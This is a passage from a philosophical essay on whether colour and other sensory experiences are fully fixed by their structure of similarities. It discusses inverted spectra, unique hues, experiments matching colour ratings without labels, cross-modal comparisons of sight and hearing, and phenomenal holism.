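Comparisons between brains and quality spaces can still be informative despite Newman's objection, provided that researchers choose the relation before looking for a match. In the comparison of V1 and V4, the relation was the distance between patterns of brain activity, and only V4 matched. If any relation had been acceptable, V1 would have matched too, since its eight patterns, one for each hue, can be arranged in 2,520 different rings, one of which has the hues in the right order. Kob's warning that analysts choose how many dimensions to keep is therefore important, because the more measures researchers try before they find a match, the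 less they can learn from it.

The same applies to machines. If a network has enough states, the claim "its states are isomorphic to human colour space" can't be false unless it specifies the relation between states. The claim "the distances between activity patterns in this layer put pairs of colours in the same order as people's ratings" might well be false, so engineers who confirmed it would learn something about the network. They would still need another reason to think the network feels those distances as similarities.

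## Colour inversion, symmetry and the unique hues

Suppose two people's colour experiences have exactly the same order of felt similarity. According to relational structuralism, a ripe tomato looks the same to both of them, but many people find it easy to imagine that it looks different to each.

John Locke described what philosophers now call the inverted spectrum in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1690. He supposed that a violet might give one person the colour experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both people would sort flowers equally well and use "blue" and "yellow" for the same flowers, so neither could discover the difference. Locke suspected that this doesn't happen, but he couldn't see how anyone would prove it.

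Two colours can't trade places unnoticed unless the other colours also move in a way that preserves every similarity. If marigolds looked blue to someone and oranges still looked orange, that person would say marigolds look nothing like oranges, and everyone else would notice. So Locke's inversion case requires colour space to have a symmetry (an automorphism) that maps blue to yellow.

### Three colours

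A creature that sees only red, green and blue might rate each pair as 50 units apart. We can reassign the three colours in six ways, by leaving them alone, swapping one of the three pairs, or moving every colour along by one in either direction. All six preserve the distances, because every distance is 50. Two such creatures could therefore agree in every rating even if one saw red wherever the other saw blue.

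Now suppose red and green are 30 apart, green and blue 40, and red and blue 50. For each pair, the table shows the distance between the colours that would replace them.

| Change | Red–green | Green–blue | Red–blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Swap red and green | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Swap green and blue | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Swap red and blue | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Red to green, green to blue, blue to red | 40 | 50 | 30 |
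| Red to blue, blue to green, green to red | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Only the top row preserves the original distances, so this structure's only symmetry is the trivial one. A creature whose red and green had been swapped would rate its old "green–blue" pair of objects as 50 apart instead of 40, so an experimenter could detect the swap.

### Swapping the axes

In Chalmers's simplified model of colour, the coordinates (1, 0, 1) can stand for a pure red or a pure blue, depending on whether the red–green or the yellow–blue scale comes first. He regards this as a version of the inverted spectrum problem, which he thinks affects every structuralist account of experience.

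Switching the red–green and blue–yellow scales swaps red with blue and green with yellow. Orange, which looks reddish and yellowish, swaps with turquoise, which looks bluish and greenish. Purple and lime stay where they are. The distances between colours don't change, so the switch is a symmetry of the model. The blog post *inverting qualia with group theory* quotes Chalmers's suggestion that this may be the best way to imagine inversion in humans.

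The model has eight symmetries that leave brightness unchanged. They are the same eight ways of rotating or flipping a ring of four hues discussed under Newman's objection. Some move red to yellow, some to green and some to blue. If human colour experience had exactly this structure, the distances between colours could not distinguish red from the other three hues.

### The lopsided solid

Human colour experience doesn't have this shape. The philosopher C. L. Hardin pointed out many irregularities in the colour solid, and in 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer used some of them to work out which inversions people could detect. Palmer concluded that people would notice if the colours of the rainbow were reversed, but might not notice three other changes. The table lists these four changes and Chalmers's switch, each with an irregularity that could reveal it.

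| Change | What trades places | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the rainbow | Red with violet, yellow with blue | Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue |
| Switching the two colour scales | Red with blue, green with yellow | Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid green |
| Reversing red–green | Red with green | Dark orange looks brown, but dark lime still looks green |
| Reversing yellow–blue and lightness | Yellow with blue, black with white | Dark orange looks brown, but pale purple still looks purple |
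| Reversing all three scales | Red with green, yellow with blue, black with white | People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow |

Differences in lightness are the most convincing. People asked to pick the lightest of several vivid samples choose yellow. Someone with a reversed rainbow would see the yellow sample as vivid blue and the blue sample as vivid yellow, so they would choose the blue one. They would choose the yellow one only if light and dark were also swapped for them, which is why lightness also changes in some of Palmer's other cases.

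The evidence from brown is less clear. Brown may seem like a separate colour from orange because of how the two look, or partly because English has separate words for them. For Palmer, whether the remaining inversions would work depends on how much such categories matter. But a single genuine irregularity would be enough to rule out an inversion, and the colour solid has many.

Lyre also thinks structuralism rules out inverted qualia. This follows from his position even without the irregularities, because he holds that two experiences with the same place in the structure can't differ. The irregularities instead help structuralists by giving each human colour a place that no other colour shares.

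### Creatures with symmetrical colours

Chalmers has replied to the point about human irregularities by imagining aliens whose colour vision is more symmetrical. The creature with three equally distant colours is a simple example. Its red, green and blue are each similar to the other two in the same way. If a colour is nothing more than its similarities to other colours, it seems that the creature should see only one colour rather than three.

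Mathematics has a comparable case in the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Swapping them throughout algebra turns every truth into another truth, but there are still two of them because they differ from each other. Likewise, a structuralist can say that the creature has three colours because each is 50 units from the other two and zero from itself, even though these distances don't determine which colour is which.

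The structuralist then has to say that there is no fact about whether two of these creatures see the same colour when they look at a tomato. This view is coherent, but intrinsicalists will find it unbelievable, since each creature sees the tomato in some definite way.

Structuralists don't have to say the same about one creature on two different days, which would be more of a problem. If tomatoes and grass swapped colours overnight, today's tomato experience would be 50 units from yesterday's. A structuralist can accept that the colours have swapped, as long as similarities hold between experiences at different times.

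### Other qualities in the same places

Intrinsicalists don't need creatures with symmetrical colour spaces to make their case. Suppose that one creature's red, green and blue are 30, 40 and 50 units apart, and another creature sees three colours that nobody else has ever seen, A, B and C, which are the same distances apart. Only one way of matching the two creatures' colours preserves these distances, so A has to be the counterpart of red, but it doesn't follow that A is red.

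A structure of any size that has no non-trivial symmetry matches another structure in at most one way. If there were two different matchings, we could follow one forwards and the other backwards to get a non-trivial symmetry of the first structure. But this argument is only about the number of matchings, and it works whatever the members of the two structures are.

If colours have natures of their own, the irregularities of the colour solid rule out swaps among the colours we have, but they may not rule out replacing them all with a different set. Similarly, suppose no two pairs of people in a room differ in height by the same amount. Nobody could trade heights without changing the pattern of differences, but everyone could grow ten centimetres and leave it intact.

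Palmer accepted something like this. Under his isomorphism constraint, people's behaviour can reveal the structure of their colour experiences, but not differences between experiences that share that structure. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, objected that there may be no such differences. Harrison argued that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of qualities with all the same relationships, and that two such sets are therefore logically impossible.

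The description of A, B and C gives only how far apart they are. But being unable to specify a quality is weak evidence that the quality is impossible. People who saw only in black and white couldn't specify red either, except by its relations to other colours, and red is possible. Harrison could answer that someone who sees red can specify it, whereas nobody could specify both sets. But that could be because of the qualities themselves or because each person has only one set to point to.

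Other replies to Palmer suggest that the structure is much richer than the colour solid. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside colour space. Red might owe some of its character to its connections with warmth or alarm. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) objects that Palmer greatly underestimated how complex a system would have to be to match human colour experience, and adds that scientists can investigate the brain processes that produce this experience.

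Both points make it harder to describe a convincing case of different qualities in the same structure, because A would need counterparts for all of red's connections, not just for its distances from green and blue. Neither point rules out such a case, since an intrinsicalist can always add the missing relations to the description and ask the question again. But the intrinsicalist's only positive reason to think that a second set of qualities exists, or could exist, is that it seems conceivable.

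### Matching 93 colours without labels

People can at least find out whether their colour experiences share a structure. The usual way to compare two people's colour ratings assumes that one person's experience of a red sample corresponds to the other's experience of the same sample, so it can't test whether the colours are swapped. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the labels and used a computer to match the colours using only the distances between them.

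The researchers recruited native English speakers online and excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers, which left 426 people with typical colour vision. Another 548 people said they were colour blind, but only 257 of them passed further checks, including an online Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most of the 257 probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

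Participants saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second and then rated how different the discs looked. With 93 colours there are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time, taking 75 from each person, and made one map from each group's 9,600 ratings.

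To compare two maps, they used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for a table of weights Γ, in which Γ_ik is large if colour i on one map probably corresponds to colour k on the other. If D and D′ are the distances on the two maps, the best table is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

The sum is large if two colours that are far apart on one map are matched with two that are close together on the other. In the toy case with distances of 30, 40 and 50, matching each colour with itself gives no misfit. Swapping red and green gives misfits of 0, 10 and 10, whose squares add up to 200 if we ignore the weights and count each pair once.

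A search like this can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the result with the smallest misfit. They then looked at the labels for the first time and counted how many colours the search had matched to themselves. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each kind of comparison. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the best match, or among the best three or five.

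| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Many of the 93 colours look alike, and the correct partner was nearly always among the best five, so most of the misses must have been narrow. The 51 per cent rate therefore doesn't mean that people with typical vision disagree about half of the colours.

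Matching typical groups with colour-blind groups failed even though their ratings had a good deal in common. In one example, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching failed because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map. The typical and colour-blind participants also used slightly different rating scales, but this seems unlikely to have had such a large effect.

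The success within the typical groups is also evidence against symmetry. If swapping red and green preserved all the distances, the swapped matching would fit as well as the correct one, and the search should have found it about half the time. But in all 20 comparisons, the search matched far more colours to themselves than chance would predict. So the structure of these 93 colours is asymmetrical enough to identify most of them at least roughly. Some of this asymmetry may come from the researchers' choice of colours, since even a symmetrical space looks asymmetrical if we sample one side more densely than the other.

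The experiment can't show that people with the same structure see the same colours, because the sum that the computer minimises contains nothing but distances. If half of the participants had seen A, B and C where the others saw red, green and blue, and had given the same ratings, every number in the table would be the same. Kawakita and colleagues say so themselves. They treat matching structures as a necessary condition for having the same experiences, and mention that a language model's colour ratings also match people's, which they don't take as a sign that it sees colours. (The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also rejects the step from similar structures to the same colours.)

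The experiment also provides little evidence about any two individuals. Pooling the ratings of 128 people hides most of the differences among them, and two random groups from one population would be alike on average even if individuals varied a lot. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

Their conjecture about mismatches is more useful to both sides. It is that two people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. Relational structuralists are committed to this. Intrinsicalists can accept it too, provided they think the natures of two colours settle how alike they are, because the similarity between two colours can then differ only if at least one of the colours does. On either view, the failed matching is a reason to think that colour-blind people differ from others in what they experience as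 well as in what they can tell apart.

### Colours that look unmixed

The objections based on inversion all depend on whether something could differ while the structure stayed the same. Structuralists can reply that these objections rely on intuitions about what is possible. Aldé (2025), in *Two geometric arguments against similarity structuralism*, tries to avoid such intuitions by arguing that similarities can't account even for the structure that colours are widely agreed to have.

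One argument concerns the unique hues. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple looks both reddish and bluish, but there is a red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Yellow, green and blue seem to have unmixed shades too. *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance* traces this idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering and quotes Hardin's claim that "exactly four" hues are elemental and the others all appear to be blends of two of them.

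The distinction between unique and binary hues is hard to find in a pattern of similarities. Orange lies between red and yellow on the hue ring, and red lies between purple and orange in the same way. Yet orange looks like a blend of its neighbours, while pure red doesn't look like a blend of purple and orange.

If we ignore brightness, Chalmers's model puts pure red at (1, 0), pure yellow at (0, −1), and an orange halfway between them at about (0.71, −0.71). Red and yellow each have a zero because each is neutral on one of the scales. If we turn the whole map by 45 degrees, orange moves to (1, 0) and red to (0.71, 0.71), so orange now has a zero and red doesn't. All the distances stay the same. The distances therefore don't determine where the axes go, and the axes set the unique hues apart. Chalmers remarks in a footnote that a model with dimensions captures the special status of these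 hues more easily than one that uses only similarity.

Structuralists could again appeal to the irregularities of the real colour solid, which isn't perfectly round, so turning it by 45 degrees would not leave it looking the same. But to account for the unique hues, they would have to find some feature of the solid that red, yellow, green and blue share and that orange, lime, turquoise and purple lack. The lightness of vivid yellow won't do, because pure blue is much darker. If someone did find such a feature, structuralists could claim that looking unmixed consists in having it, but until then Aldé's argument has some force.

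### Why grey is not a reddish green

Aldé's other argument concerns the rule for combining six pure colours, the four unique hues plus black and white. Red combines with yellow to give orange and with blue to give purple, but nothing looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. Black and white, however, combine with every hue and with each other.

Grey is an awkward case for a view based on similarity, because a colour can lie between two others without being a blend of them. On the colour solid, a straight line from black to white passes through grey, and so does a line from red to green if the two are equally vivid and equally light. In terms of distance, then, grey is between both pairs. Yet it looks like a blend of black and white and does not look at all reddish or greenish.

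Mixing paints teaches children that green is a mixture of yellow and blue, but pure green still doesn't look yellowish or bluish to most people. This is a reply to the possible structuralist objection that people learn to think of grey as a mixture of black and white by mixing paints.

### Doubts about the unique hues

Both of Aldé's arguments assume that the distinction between pure and mixed colours is real. Arstila, in *What makes unique hues unique?*, finds none of the reasons philosophers have given for it adequate. Arstila separates the division into unique and mixed hues from the similarities among hues, which don't divide hues into two kinds. Philosophers have usually treated the division as more basic because it can explain the similarities. On this view, orange resembles red because there is some red in it.

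Neural evidence for the distinction between pure and blended hues is weaker than one might expect. The colour scales that researchers measure in the early visual system don't match the red, yellow, green and blue that people pick out as pure, even though Hering's pairs of opposites resemble the opposed scales in the standard model of vision. Searches for a later brain response that sets these hues apart have had mixed results.

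People can disagree about pure green more than Clark's example of differing chip choices suggests. *Locating the Unique Hues* discusses a study by Schefrin and Werner in which the wavelengths that some people with normal vision chose as pure green overlapped with those that others chose as pure blue. So some lights look purely green to one person and purely blue to another. This real disagreement resembles Locke's case on a small scale, and it was discovered because both people could report whether they saw any trace of another hue.

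Each person may still have a pure green, as Clark pointed out, so such disagreements don't show that there are no unique hues. If anything, they support the distinction slightly, because people who disagree about which light looks pure green still seem to know what they are looking for. But experimenters who ask for a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish already assume Hering's scheme, and their instructions might lead people to give answers that fit it.

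Aldé discusses some of the criticisms of the pure colours and rejects them. The arguments are only as strong as that defence, so they depend a little more on judgements about how things look than they first appear to. They improve on the usual objection in one respect, because they concern colours people actually see. Experimenters can study whether orange looks more mixed than red, whereas nobody can study A, B and C.

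### Adding a relation of blending

Structuralists who accept the unique hues can describe colours by which ones look like blends of others, as well as by how similar they are. A unique hue is then one that doesn't look like a blend of any others. They would give up the claim that similarities and differences exhaust phenomenal character, but keep the idea that a colour is its place in a pattern of relations.

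Blending and similarity together describe colour better than either does alone. Blending alone does not identify each colour. Suppose we know only which of the six pure colours combine with which. Black and white combine with all five of the others, and each hue with only four, so we can tell the hues from black and white. But black and white could trade places, and the four hues form a ring in which each combines with its two neighbours. The ring has eight symmetries, and swapping black and white doubles the total to sixteen. Under some of these, red trades places with blue or with green. Similarity can resolve most of the remaining ambiguity, for instance because vivid yellow is closer to white than vivid blue is.

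Adding the relation raises the question of what makes orange a blend of red and yellow. An intrinsicalist can say that experiences of orange have two components, each with its own quality, and that the unique hues are the qualities that make up the others. *Unique Hues* compares colours with tastes, which people experience as more or less salty, sweet, bitter or sour, and says that such basic intensities contribute a lot to perceived similarity. If that is right, orange resembles red because it is partly reddish, and the similarity depends on how much red each colour contains.

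A structuralist can answer that "reddish" is relational, so being partly reddish is just standing in the blending relation to red. Aldé's arguments don't rule out this reply, because they are directed only against similarity, not against relations in general. But blending is harder than similarity to separate from the qualities it relates. People can judge that two shades are alike without saying in what respect, but to see orange as a blend of red and yellow, they have to find some red in it.

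## Could two senses share one structure and still feel different?

The inverted spectrum swaps colours with other colours, but a colour might also have the same place in a structure as a sound. Suppose sight and hearing had isomorphic quality spaces, so that every colour had a counterpart among sounds, and any two colours were exactly as alike as their counterparts. If phenomenal character consists only of similarities and differences, it seems a colour and its counterpart should have the same character. Few people would accept that hearing a sound could be just like seeing the colour red.

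Structuralists often avoid this problem by considering one sense at a time. Fink and colleagues, for example, require brain activity to preserve the structure of the corresponding domain of experiences, such as colour. But this requirement doesn't explain what makes a domain one of colours rather than sounds.

### A field of sounds

Chalmers suggests that his simplified model of vision, which assigns three numbers to each point of a flat field, might describe a field of sounds equally well. Some structuralists would deny this, because they think visual and auditory qualities ultimately differ in their structure.

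Human hearing doesn't fit the model. The model gives each point exactly one colour, and we do see a single colour when red and green lights shine on the same spot. But we usually hear two notes from the same loudspeaker as two notes. In *On sensory similarities*, Spence and Di Stefano describe a 1980 experiment in which Robert Erickson and Ellen Covey asked people whether various stimuli seemed to be one thing or more than one. People tended to judge a mixture of two hues as one thing and a pair of tones as more than one, with tastes somewhere in between. Hearing is also worse than sight at size and shape, although, as Rosenthal points out, it is reasonably good at location.

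These differences don't rule out a creature that hears exactly one sound at each point of a field, with sharp edges between sounds and three scales of quality arranged like those of colour. A structuralist has to say that this creature's experiences would be just like seeing colours. That seems more absurd than it is, because we probably imagine the field as ordinary sounds coming from many directions, which have a different structure.

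### Hues and notes in a ring

Notes an octave apart share a name, so a rising scale passes through twelve notes from C to B and then reaches another C. Diana Deutsch explains in Acoustics Today (2010) that theorists have long drawn pitch as a helix with one turn per octave. In the 1960s, the psychologist Roger Shepard flattened the helix into a ring. A Shepard tone combines several tones an octave apart, such as a series of Cs, with the highest and lowest quieter than those in the middle. Listeners can tell that the note is a C but not which C. When the twelve notes are played in order, each sounds higher than the last, and the return from B to C sounds like another step up, so the scale seems to rise forever as it repeats.

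The hues and the Shepard tones each form a ring in which nearer points are more alike, and the two are isomorphic if considered only as rings. If this ring structure were all there was to their character, red would have the same character as some note. We couldn't say which note, because one ring can be rotated to any position against the other.

There are several structural differences, however.

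| | Hues | Shepard tones |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Neither way round the ring is up | One way round sounds like rising |
| Blending | Orange looks like a blend of its neighbours | C sharp doesn't sound like a blend of C and D |
| Special points | Four hues look unmixed to most people | No note sounds purer than the rest |
| Links across the ring | Hues far apart on the ring look unlike | C can sound closely related to G, nearly halfway round |

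The last difference depends partly on how people listen. In *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, Shepard (1982) describes a second ring, in which each note is next to the notes a musical fifth away, as C is next to G. But he says that such special relations arise when people interpret the tones musically.

Both rings are also lopsided. Vivid yellow is lighter than the other vivid hues. Deutsch reports in Acoustics Today that listeners hear the notes in one part of the ring as higher and those in the opposite part as lower, even though notes half an octave apart, such as C and F sharp, are equally far apart in both directions. Listeners differ on which part sounds higher, whereas people largely agree that yellow is the lightest hue.

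Some of the resemblance between the rings may come from how researchers draw them. On a mailing list for hearing researchers, Giordano warned that multidimensional scaling can produce a circle even when there isn't one in the data. Pastore, in *What is the goal of finding an auditory circle analogy*, called the classic colour circle a simplified version of the outer edge of colour space.

Structuralists can therefore say that red is unlike any note because some hues look like blends of others, while notes seem to rise in pitch. This difference is real but seems too small to explain how different colours are from sounds. If Shepard tones stopped seeming to rise and four of them began to sound pure, it is hard to believe they would also begin to look coloured.

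### Louder, brighter and warmer

Scales of intensity are a simpler case. Loudness, brightness and warmth each run from faint to strong, and their ordering has little structure beyond that. But they differ at the low end, because warmth starts from a neutral point with cold on the other side, while a sound that gets quieter eventually becomes silence.

The scales may also differ in how many steps people can tell apart. Suppose someone can distinguish 100 levels of brightness and 150 of loudness. If we count just-noticeable differences, as Rosenthal does, these scales have different structures. But sharper eyesight could remove that difference by adding 50 levels of brightness, and nobody would expect lights to feel like sounds as a result.

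Structuralists can reply that no two complete human quality spaces are isomorphic, and they are probably right. But the structural differences don't match the felt ones. A scale of greys from black to white is a line, like loudness, and its structure has much less in common with the three-dimensional colour solid. Yet greys seem far more like colours than like sounds. The obvious structuralist explanation is that greys run up the middle of the colour solid, surrounded by reds and blues but not by sounds. This explanation relies on relations beyond the shape of the grey scale, and to explain why greys are unlike sounds, structuralists have to say how sight and hearing are related.

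### One space for all the senses

Structuralists can try to place all the senses in one larger space, in which even the faintest light is far from the faintest sound. Ross (2007), in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, notes that a series of barely distinguishable steps leads from red to any other colour, but that no such series leads from red to C sharp. Rosenthal similarly treats the senses as having separate spaces, because no light is just noticeably different from a sound. But the lack of intermediate steps only shows that the larger space would have gaps, and points on either side of a gap can still be a definite distance apart.

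The larger space requires qualities of different senses to resemble each other to varying degrees, and researchers have long disagreed about whether they do. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz thought it made no sense to ask whether sweetness is more like red or blue. The psychologist Lawrence Marks thought that low notes on a bassoon are more like brown or black than like yellow or white. In *Cross-modal perception*, Marks (1995) also said that the similarity between higher pitch and greater brightness need not reflect anything the two share in the environment.

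People can match qualities across senses when asked to. Spence and Di Stefano (2024), in *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?*, quote Erich von Hornbostel's remark that anyone can find the piano note that is as bright as lilac smells, although most people think the task is nonsense at first. In 1931 von Hornbostel had three people match notes and scents to shades of grey. Notes and scents that matched the same grey also seemed to match each other, so he concluded that all the senses share a dimension of brightness.

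In 1934 the psychologist Nathan Cohen suggested instead that people might match a low note to a dark grey because each is near the bottom of its own scale, just as we might match the shortest child in a class to the cheapest car in a showroom. If so, people can match items from two completely separate spaces.

The two explanations predict different results when experimenters change the range of stimuli. If people compare positions, a given note should match a different grey when the other notes are higher. Barbara Mellers and Michael Birnbaum found in 1982 that the range affects people's judgements. But Heller, in *Cross-Modal Correspondence*, says researchers have interpreted the available results as falling halfway between the two predictions.

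In another test, people hear a tone, adjust a light to seem, say, twice as intense as the tone, and then adjust a second tone to seem three times as intense as the light. If loudness and brightness share a scale, the final tone should be equally loud whether doubling or tripling comes first. *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness* reports a large replication of an earlier experiment of this kind. The replication produced stronger evidence than the first experiment, but that evidence supported the prediction for some people and went against it for others, and the group results were inconclusive.

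A few researchers have asked people directly how similar they find sensations from different senses. In a 1989 study that Spence and Di Stefano describe, Marks had eight people rate the similarity of pairs drawn from nine tones and five white lights, including pairs of a tone and a light. The ratings fitted a map on which tones and lights could share one dimension of brightness. In another study, people rated sugar as more like vanilla than like salt, although vanilla is mainly a smell and the other two are tastes. Spence and Di Stefano think this may be one of the few real cases of felt similarity between senses, and suggest that it arises because people often eat sugar and vanilla together.

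The evidence for a larger space is therefore weak outside taste and smell. A researcher could draw a single map from people's ratings, but those people may be comparing positions on separate scales or relying on associations and emotions. Spence and Di Stefano point out that people match music with paintings that have a similar mood, which doesn't mean the music sounds like the painting looks.

Even a well-supported larger space might leave something out. Imagine a creature whose only experiences are a dim light, a bright light, a quiet sound and a loud sound, with these distances between them:

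| | Dim | Bright | Quiet | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Bright | 30 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Quiet | 40 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Loud | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The four experiences form a rectangle. A structuralist can say that dim and quiet are different qualities, because they are 40 units apart. But if the two lights swap places with the two sounds, every distance stays the same. So the distances show that the creature has two kinds of experience, but not which kind is visual.

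Human senses are probably too irregular for two of them to share one structure. For instance, the smell of vanilla is similar to the taste of sugar, and no colour is. But if similarities across senses help determine how an experience feels, the look of red depends partly on how different it is from smells and tastes, so someone who had never been able to smell might see a slightly different red.

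Structuralists also have to be careful about which criteria they use to build the space. Macpherson, in *The Space of Sensory Modalities*, proposes comparing whole senses, including bat echolocation and the infrared sense of snakes, by what they represent, what stimulates them, which organs they use, and what their experiences are like. This may be a good way to classify senses, but a structuralist who uses the last criterion to explain why sight feels different from hearing is assuming the difference they need to explain.

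### Links to space, action and feeling

Structuralists could count other connections as part of the structure. A patch of red has edges and moves across the visual field when we turn our heads, whereas a smell has no clear outline. Pain makes us pull away. These connections distinguish the senses much better than the number of steps on a scale does.

However, many of these connections are not similarities between experiences, so a structuralist who relies on them is giving up relational structuralism for something closer to functionalism. Some of the connections also seem to be learned. *Representationalism and Molyneux's question* (Weger 2024) discusses whether someone born blind who gained sight could immediately recognise by eye a cube they knew by touch. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested people who had gained sight through treatment. At first these people could not match what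 they saw to what they had felt, but they soon learned to. Critics reply that the participants' new vision may have been too poor to make out the shapes.

If people do have to learn these links, and the links are part of what makes sight feel visual, then sight should feel less visual at first than it does later. This is possible, but it seems more natural to say that people learn what to do with experiences that already differ from touch. A structuralist can answer that sight and touch differ in other ways from the start, but then the learned links don't explain the difference.

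### A creature with one simple sense

The remaining option is to accept that isomorphic senses would feel the same. Similarly, Rosenthal says that a quality space with two matching halves would represent the qualities in one half as identical to those in the other, so it would in effect "fold over on itself".

Folding makes little sense for the creature with two lights and two sounds, because it can tell them apart. It is more plausible when two creatures have one sense each. Suppose one creature senses only light and another senses only sound, and their experiences vary only in intensity, with ten degrees each. Neither has emotions or a sense of place. Intrinsicalists will say that one creature's experiences might be like brightness and the other's like loudness.

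Structuralists can't appeal to a larger space here, because neither creature has any other experiences. Appealing to all possible qualities doesn't help much, since ten degrees of intensity could fit into that larger space along brightness, loudness or warmth. Rosenthal could distinguish the two creatures by what they detect, because he identifies mental qualities by the stimuli they enable a creature to tell apart. But then connecting the first creature's brain to an ear instead of an eye could change what its experiences were like even if nothing in its brain changed. Weger also objects to characterising qualities by stimuli, because people differ over which light looks pure green.

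The most consistent structuralist answer is that both creatures experience intensity and nothing more. Spence and Di Stefano observe that people never encounter "intensity-as-such", only the intensity of a sound, a light or some other sensation. That is good evidence about people, whose sounds also have pitch and location and contrast with what they see, but these creatures' experiences have none of those features. When we insist that their experiences must be like either brightness or loudness, we may just be imagining that they have one of our senses.

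So the case of the single-sense creature is unlikely to persuade a structuralist. The greys are a better test, because anyone with ordinary sight and hearing can notice that grey is more like red than like a hum. Relational structuralists can explain this only if sights and sounds stand in relations of felt similarity, and the matching experiments have not yet established that they do.

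## Whether an experience depends on experiences one is not having

A structuralist who thinks that red is nothing more than its distances from other colours has to include its distance from blue, even when someone is looking at a red wall and seeing no blue. On this view, if that person lost the ability to see blue, the wall should look at least slightly different to them, even if their brain responded to it exactly as before.

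Phenomenal holism is the claim that the character of one experience depends on the whole space of experiences the subject could have. Relational structuralism seems to imply holism, because changing any part of the space changes how everything else is related to that part. Intrinsicalists can say that the experience of red keeps its character when other parts of the space change.

Structuralists could avoid holism by defining red as a place among all possible qualities, including those the person can't experience. Losing the ability to experience blue would then not change what red is like for that person. But structuralists would have to explain what gives the person's experience its place in that larger order. Neurophenomenal structuralists would presumably point to the pattern of similarities in the person's own brain, which brings holism back.

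### Thermometers and maps

Fleming and Shea distinguish two hypotheses about how a quality space affects experience. On the "instantiated relations" hypothesis, people experience relations only between qualities they are experiencing. Someone who sees orange next to red experiences their similarity, but the difference between orange and a blue that is not present adds nothing to the experience. Fleming and Shea compare this to a thermometer. Each level of mercury stands for a temperature, and the levels form an ordered system, but a single reading represents only one temperature.

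On the "whole-structure" hypothesis, the entire space affects every experience in it, much as the whole of a phone's map affects what its blue dot represents. The dot shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen, so if the map covered a larger or smaller area, the dot would represent something different even if it stayed in the same spot. Fleming and Shea draw on the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau for an extreme case, a creature that could only ever experience a single flash of light. On this hypothesis, the flash would not look any particular colour to the creature.

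It may seem strange that experiences nobody is having could affect an actual one. Fleming and Shea reply that which experiences are possible depends on the brain's actual wiring, which stays in place while activity changes, much as a map stays in place while a dot moves across it. This also suggests that the possible experiences that count are those the present wiring allows.

Structuralists who define qualities by a person's own space need the whole-structure hypothesis to be true, but its truth would not prove their view. The rest of the space could affect how red looks without being all there is to it.

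### Which theories of consciousness fit

The instantiated relations hypothesis is compatible with all the theories that Fleming and Shea consider, but the whole-structure hypothesis fits some better than others. It suits "localist" theories, on which activity in sensory areas is enough for experience, because those areas contain the wiring as well as the activity. It also suits "lean" theories, on which a further process makes a sensory state conscious by marking it as reliable or sharing it widely, without copying what it represents.

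Holism is harder to combine with theories of consciousness that require a full copy of the sensory information. On the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, sensory information becomes conscious only when the brain represents it again in a central network. On Rosenthal's theory, a person has to have a thought about the sensory state. If the whole colour space affected how red looks, the copy or the thought would apparently have to include the whole space. Rosenthal holds that people can appreciate relations between qualities that occur together but not between qualities that occur at different times. He can therefore define mental qualities by their places in a space and still reject holism about what people feel.

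Lau's own theory explains how experiences feel by similarities between signals in the front of the brain that track sensory states. Fleming and Shea think the theory can accommodate the hypothesis only if those signals reproduce the whole structure.

### Cutting paper and cutting rubber

One way to test the hypotheses would be to stop the neurons that encode one dimension of a quality space from firing. The remaining qualities should seem the same if the instantiated relations hypothesis is true, and different if the whole-structure hypothesis is true.

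However, silencing some neurons might also change how others respond. Fleming and Shea compare this to cutting a piece out of a stretched rubber sheet, which moves the points on the rest of the sheet. If so, a change in experience would show only that one part of the brain influences another, which everyone accepts. The proper test is more like cutting a piece out of a paper map, which leaves every other point where it was. Experimenters would have to alter the network and then stimulate neurons to recreate exactly the activity that used to go with red. If the experience still differed, the whole-structure hypothesis would be right.

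The closest result so far comes from Song and colleagues, who used training meant to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field and found that the perceived distance between other, untrained points changed too. Fleming and Shea find this intriguing, but it is weak evidence for holism. The training may have changed the brain's response to the untrained points, as in the rubber sheet. The participants were also judging a distance between things they could see, so the result concerns instantiated relations.

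Interfering with the front of the brain could help test the theories that require a full copy. On those theories, similarities only in sensory areas might affect what people do but not what they feel. Magnetic stimulation or damage in frontal areas might therefore change people's similarity judgements. The more precise methods can mostly be used only in animals, which can't describe their experiences.

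Even a human participant might struggle to report the result. After losing blue, someone could still say that red looked more like orange than like yellow, but they would have to rely on memory, like Dennett's coffee tasters, to say whether red itself had changed. A better test would use someone who could directly compare a full colour space with a reduced one.

### Colour-blind in one eye

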